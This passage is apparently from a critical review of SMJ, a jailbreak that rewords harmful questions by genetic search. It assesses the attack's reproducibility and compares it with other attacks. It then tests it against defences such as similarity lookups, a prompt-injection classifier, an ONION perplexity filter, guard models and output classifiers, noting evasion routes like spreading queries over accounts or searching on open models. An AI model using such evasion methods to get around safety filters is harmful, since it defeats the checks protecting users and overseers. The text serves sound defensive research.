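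SMJ also falls outside the largest recent effort to reproduce such attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks from their papers. The success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, and the differences above and below nearly cancelled out. But the study included only papers that report results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two standard sets of harmful requests, and Li and colleagues used neither. The study also applied each paper's own definition of success wherever feasible, so including SMJ would have tested whether its 66 per cent rate is reproducible but would not have addressed the keyword problem.

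Results for older attacks give little reason to assume that SMJ's success rates would carry over to newer models. Prompts that AutoDAN-GA evolved on Llama-2 succeeded on 61.9 per cent of requests with a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but on less than 1 per cent with a June 2023 version of GPT-4. *ForgeDAN* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested GCG and AutoDAN-HGA on four more recent models. GCG's success rate was below 4 per cent on all of them, and AutoDAN-HGA's ranged from 11 to 45 per cent.

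Researchers have continued to develop SMJ's two ideas, rewording the question and searching with a genetic algorithm, but usually separately. Among rewording attacks, MIST is the most similar to SMJ, though Zheng and colleagues did not compare the two. Mu lists another that puts the request into the past tense. Most of the evolutionary attacks went back to adding text around the question. ForgeDAN evolves templates, and counts a success only when one classifier labels the reply as compliant and another labels it as harmful. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) evolves descriptions of a character for the model to play. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm to optimize strings appended to the question, whereas GCG optimizes such strings using gradients. LASH uses a genetic algorithm to decide how much to take from each of several earlier attacks.

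## Whether SMJ evades defences

Li and colleagues compared SMJ's prompts with AutoDAN-GA's on three measures that a defender might use: similarity to the original question, the verdict of a prompt-injection classifier, and the number of words that make a sentence less fluent. SMJ scores far better on all three, and Li and colleagues conclude that it resists defences that set a threshold on any of them. They built a filter from only the third measure and measured attack success rates with it in place.

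### Similarity to the original question

A defender cannot filter prompts by their similarity to the original question, because a chat service receives only the prompt. The defender would first have to work out what the attacker wants to know, and could then refuse without measuring similarity. If the original question were available, a filter that rejected every prompt less than 50 per cent similar to it would stop AutoDAN-GA, whose prompts average about 5 per cent, and let most of SMJ's through.

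A defender can keep a list of known harmful questions and reject any prompt that is too similar to one of them. This kind of filter would detect SMJ more easily than AutoDAN-GA, because SMJ searches for prompts that are highly similar to the original question. Suppose the list held the 100 test questions and the cut-off was 70 per cent, the same as the paper's similarity floor. The filter would catch every SMJ prompt counted in the headline success rates and none of AutoDAN-GA's successful prompts. A real list would be less complete, and the filter would also catch harmless questions, since embedding similarity mainly reflects topic.

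*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well such lookups withstand rewording. Its defence first compares each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts. A language model then checks the prompts that pass against summaries of published attack methods. To test the defence, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini swap synonyms into 1,440 jailbreak prompts for up to 20 rounds, stopping when a prompt's similarity fell below the lookup's threshold.

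| | Original prompts | Reworded prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the similarity lookup | not given | 16.1% |
| Passed the whole input check | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Jailbroke the target model | 4.9% | 1.4% |

Most prompts still matched the list after 20 rounds, and rewording weakened the attack overall. Chang and colleagues suggest that the edits may also have removed some of what made the prompts work.

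However, these were known jailbreak prompts, and many were built on templates. A long template can lose dozens of words and still resemble its source, but a ten-word question can lose far fewer. A reworded plain question might also not resemble anything in a list of jailbreak prompts. The defence also flagged 1.6 per cent of harmless prompts, sometimes because the lookup matched them by topic. For example, a request to plan a day in Rome matched a travel-itinerary prompt in a public jailbreak collection.

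Li and colleagues suggest watching for someone who sends many similar inputs and refusing to answer them, but they did not test this defence. It would detect the search instead of the final prompt, and it seems well suited to SMJ, which can send more than a thousand rewordings of one question. Ordinary users also rephrase a question when they get a poor answer, so the filter would have to tolerate at least a few attempts. An attacker could spread the queries over several accounts. The defence would not help with open models like the three in the paper, which an attacker can run privately. An attacker could also search on an open model and send only the final prompt to a hosted one, though SMJ's prompts mostly transferred poorly.

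### The prompt-injection classifier

The second measure uses a small text classifier from Laiyer.ai, which later became part of the security company Protect AI. It labels an input as either a prompt injection or a normal prompt. It flagged none of SMJ's prompts as injections, but flagged 100 per cent of the AutoDAN-GA prompts made for Llama-2, 99 per cent of those for Vicuna and 99.6 per cent of those for Guanaco.

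It also flagged none of the original questions, so it evidently detects something about the form of a prompt rather than whether the request is harmful. SMJ's prompts have the form of an ordinary question.

The classifier's training data support the same conclusion. According to Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection*, about 30 per cent of the examples were injections and 70 per cent were "good prompts". The sources included a collection of ChatGPT jailbreak prompts, so AutoDAN-GA's DAN-style templates probably look much like some of the training texts. The classifier may do badly on styles or topics missing from its training set, according to the card.

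Strictly speaking, the classifier is meant to detect prompt injection, not jailbreaks. Prompt injection means slipping instructions into an application that joins a user's text to the developer's prompt, while jailbreaking targets the model's safety training. Protect AI makes this distinction in *NEW to LLM Guard*, its announcement of the classifier's second version, and says it removed most jailbreaks from the training data. It recommends a separate scan for jailbreaks in both the prompt and the output.

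The test does show a weakness in services that put a template detector in front of the model. This setup depends on the detector to stop disguised questions and on the model to refuse plain ones. A reworded question that the model answers gets past both.

### ONION and the cut-off

ONION is a defence against backdoor attacks, which rely on a hidden trigger. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, observed that most triggers in text are words or sentences that don't belong where the attacker puts them. Their example is "I really love cf this 3D movie", where "cf" is the trigger. ONION looks for such words in four steps:

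1. GPT-2 computes the perplexity of the whole sentence.
2. ONION removes one word and computes the perplexity again, and repeats this for every word.
3. Each word gets a suspicion score, which is the perplexity of the whole sentence minus the perplexity without that word.
4. ONION deletes every word whose score is above a threshold and passes the rest of the sentence to the model.

In an example with invented figures, the sentence about the film has a perplexity of 900. Removing "cf" lowers it to 150, while removing "movie" raises it to 1,000. The suspicion score is 900 − 150 = 750 for "cf" and 900 − 1,000 = −100 for "movie", so ONION would delete "cf" and keep "movie".

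Qi and colleagues tuned the threshold on a separate set of examples, setting it as low as they could without harming accuracy on normal text. ONION still removed an average of 0.63 words from each normal sentence in a set of film reviews. In one review with the trigger "mn", it deleted both "mn" and the ordinary word "screen".

Li and colleagues changed the method in two ways. They set the suspicion threshold at 0, so a word counts as an outlier if removing it lowers the perplexity at all. They also counted the outlier words rather than deleting them, and rejected the whole prompt if the count was above a second threshold. The table gives the results for Llama-2, Vicuna and Guanaco, in that order.

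| Prompts | Mean outlier words | ASR behind the filter (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original question | 1.6 / 1.6 / 1.6 | 1.4 / 32.0 / 47.0 |
| AutoDAN-GA | 22.2 / 19.7 / 14.4 | 2.0 / 13.4 / 15.0 |
| SMJ | 2.5 / 2.1 / 2.0 | 66.0 / 98.6 / 100.0 |

The filter removes most of AutoDAN-GA's successes and none of SMJ's. The paper's abstract highlights the resulting gap on Vicuna, where SMJ's success rate is 98.6% and AutoDAN-GA's is 13.4%, a difference of 85.2 percentage points. SMJ already led by 18.8 points without any defence, and the filter added the other 66.4 by blocking AutoDAN-GA's attacks.

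The second threshold could not have lowered SMJ's success rates, whatever SMJ's prompts looked like. For each target model, Li and colleagues set it at the largest number of outlier words found in any SMJ prompt, and the filter rejects only prompts that exceed it. Had they used AutoDAN-GA's largest count instead, the filter would have rejected no AutoDAN-GA prompts. A defender has to choose a threshold before seeing the attack, usually by deciding how many harmless prompts they are willing to reject. Li and colleagues report no results on harmless prompts.

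The outlier counts don't depend on that choice. SMJ's prompts average only 0.4 to 0.8 more outlier words than the original questions, while AutoDAN-GA's have about 9 to 14 times as many as the originals. A threshold that let ordinary short questions through would probably let most of SMJ's prompts through too. The counts can still overlap despite these averages. About one in six of AutoDAN-GA's successes on Guanaco passed the filter, so either some of its prompts have few outlier words or at least one SMJ prompt has many.

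Much of the difference in outlier counts may reflect length, since AutoDAN-GA prompts are much longer and so have more words that could count as outliers under GPT-2. For illustration, suppose an SMJ prompt has 12 words and an AutoDAN-GA prompt has 300. Then 2.5 outliers would be about 21 per cent of the SMJ prompt, while 22 outliers would be only about 7 per cent of the AutoDAN-GA prompt, so the more fluent text could get the higher count. A word limit might separate the two attacks just as well, and either filter would tend to reject a user who pastes in a long email and asks for a summary.

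The original version of ONION might be a harder test for SMJ. Deleting two words from a short question could easily make the attack fail if the model answered only because of the exact wording, or leave a question that no longer makes sense.

### Guards that judge what a prompt asks

Li and colleagues did not test SMJ against a filter that judges whether a request is harmful, although they mention that Vicuna's online demo already screened users' inputs with OpenAI's moderation tool. Many services now use a guard model, a second model that reads the prompt, the reply or both and labels them safe or unsafe. No published study seems to have tested SMJ's prompts on a guard model, so the evidence comes from other kinds of rewording.

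The closest evidence is from Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. Karne took 647 harmful requests and prepared three versions of each, which asked for the same thing more or less openly. Language-model judges checked that the intent had not changed, and two people confirmed this on a sample. The target model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, was given eight attempts at each version. It answered 12 of the bluntest versions at least once, and 340 of the least explicit ones.

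Four guard models showed the opposite trend. With each set to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, they flagged between 76 and 99 per cent of the blunt versions but only 15 to 59 per cent of the least explicit. For 344 requests, the target model refused the blunt version but answered a softer one. The best guard let 153 of these through and the worst 321. Two automatic graders judged the answers against the original requests and agreed that 297 of the 344 requests had received at least one harmful answer.

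Karne argues that the model and the guards both mistakenly treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. In one experiment, Karne left the text of the softer requests unchanged and shifted one guard's internal activations in the direction that distinguishes blunt wording from indirect wording. The guard had been flagging 26 per cent of the requests that the model answered, and after the shift it flagged all of them.

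This supports SMJ's central idea better than the paper's own defence tests do, but it doesn't show how well SMJ itself would evade guards. SMJ's synonyms and sentence patterns are not designed to make a question less explicit, and a rewording that keeps most of the original words may keep the ones that trigger a guard. On the other hand, SMJ discards every candidate that the target model refuses, and in Karne's results, guards tend to miss the requests that a model answers.

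Retraining can close much of the gap. Karne fine-tuned one guard on all three versions of 450 harmful requests, and its detection of the answered requests in a held-out set rose from 24 to 98 per cent. But it also began to flag 16 per cent of harmless requests with indirect wording. When the training data also included harmless requests at all three levels, that false-alarm rate fell to 1.1 per cent and detection was still 89 per cent. However, the guard flagged 9 per cent of harmless requests containing an alarming word, such as how to "kill" a computer process, compared with 0.4 per cent before.

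Guards are also inconsistent when they classify replies. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, paraphrased model responses and other statements and scored them with six open guard models. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe. Among texts that a guard confidently classified as unsafe, between 36 and 75 per cent had at least one paraphrase that it classified as safe. The reverse happened less than 1 per cent of the time for texts that it confidently classified as safe.

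That asymmetry would favour an attacker who can try many versions, but the figures for unsafe texts are uncertain. They include rates such as 50.00 and 75.00 per cent, so there were probably few such texts. The language model that checked the paraphrases was also unreliable. On a standard set of sentence pairs, human ratings showed that only 64 per cent of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning, before a further filter on its confidence was applied. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore have been correct. Training the guards to give all paraphrases of a text similar scores cut the rate of changed verdicts by 45 to 81 per cent, and accuracy rose slightly for five of the six guards. Pinneri and Louizos did not test paraphrases written to evade the guard.

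*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, October 2026) found much less sensitivity to wording in 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe. Rewording the user's request in English changed the verdicts of the general-purpose models by at most 1.4 percentage points more than a trivial change in spacing did. For guards built for this task, this difference averaged 1.3 to 3.5 points. The results are compatible with Karne's because these guards were judging an action, and the action stayed the same when the request changed. The strongest guard gave identical verdicts when it could not see the request.

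The same reasoning supports checking the model's reply. Rewording can make a harmful question look milder, but if the attack has really worked, the answer contains harmful material. An output filter can check for that material however the question was phrased.

Output filters vary widely in the share of jailbreaks they catch. Chang and colleagues looked at jailbreak prompts that had produced unsafe replies from a 6-billion-parameter model. Of the prompts that got past the input check, the output check caught 3 per cent with OpenAI's moderation tool, 14 per cent with Meta's Llama Guard 4 and 16 per cent with GuardrailAgent. AutoDefense, which checks only outputs, caught 47 per cent of the full set.

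Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report much stronger results for a system at Anthropic that covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system judges the reply together with the prompt, while the model is still writing. A classifier that needs little computation screens every exchange by reading the model's internal activations, and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate stage. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. But the testers were looking for one method that worked on every question. SMJ searches separately for each question, so their failure doesn't rule out a rewording that works on just one.
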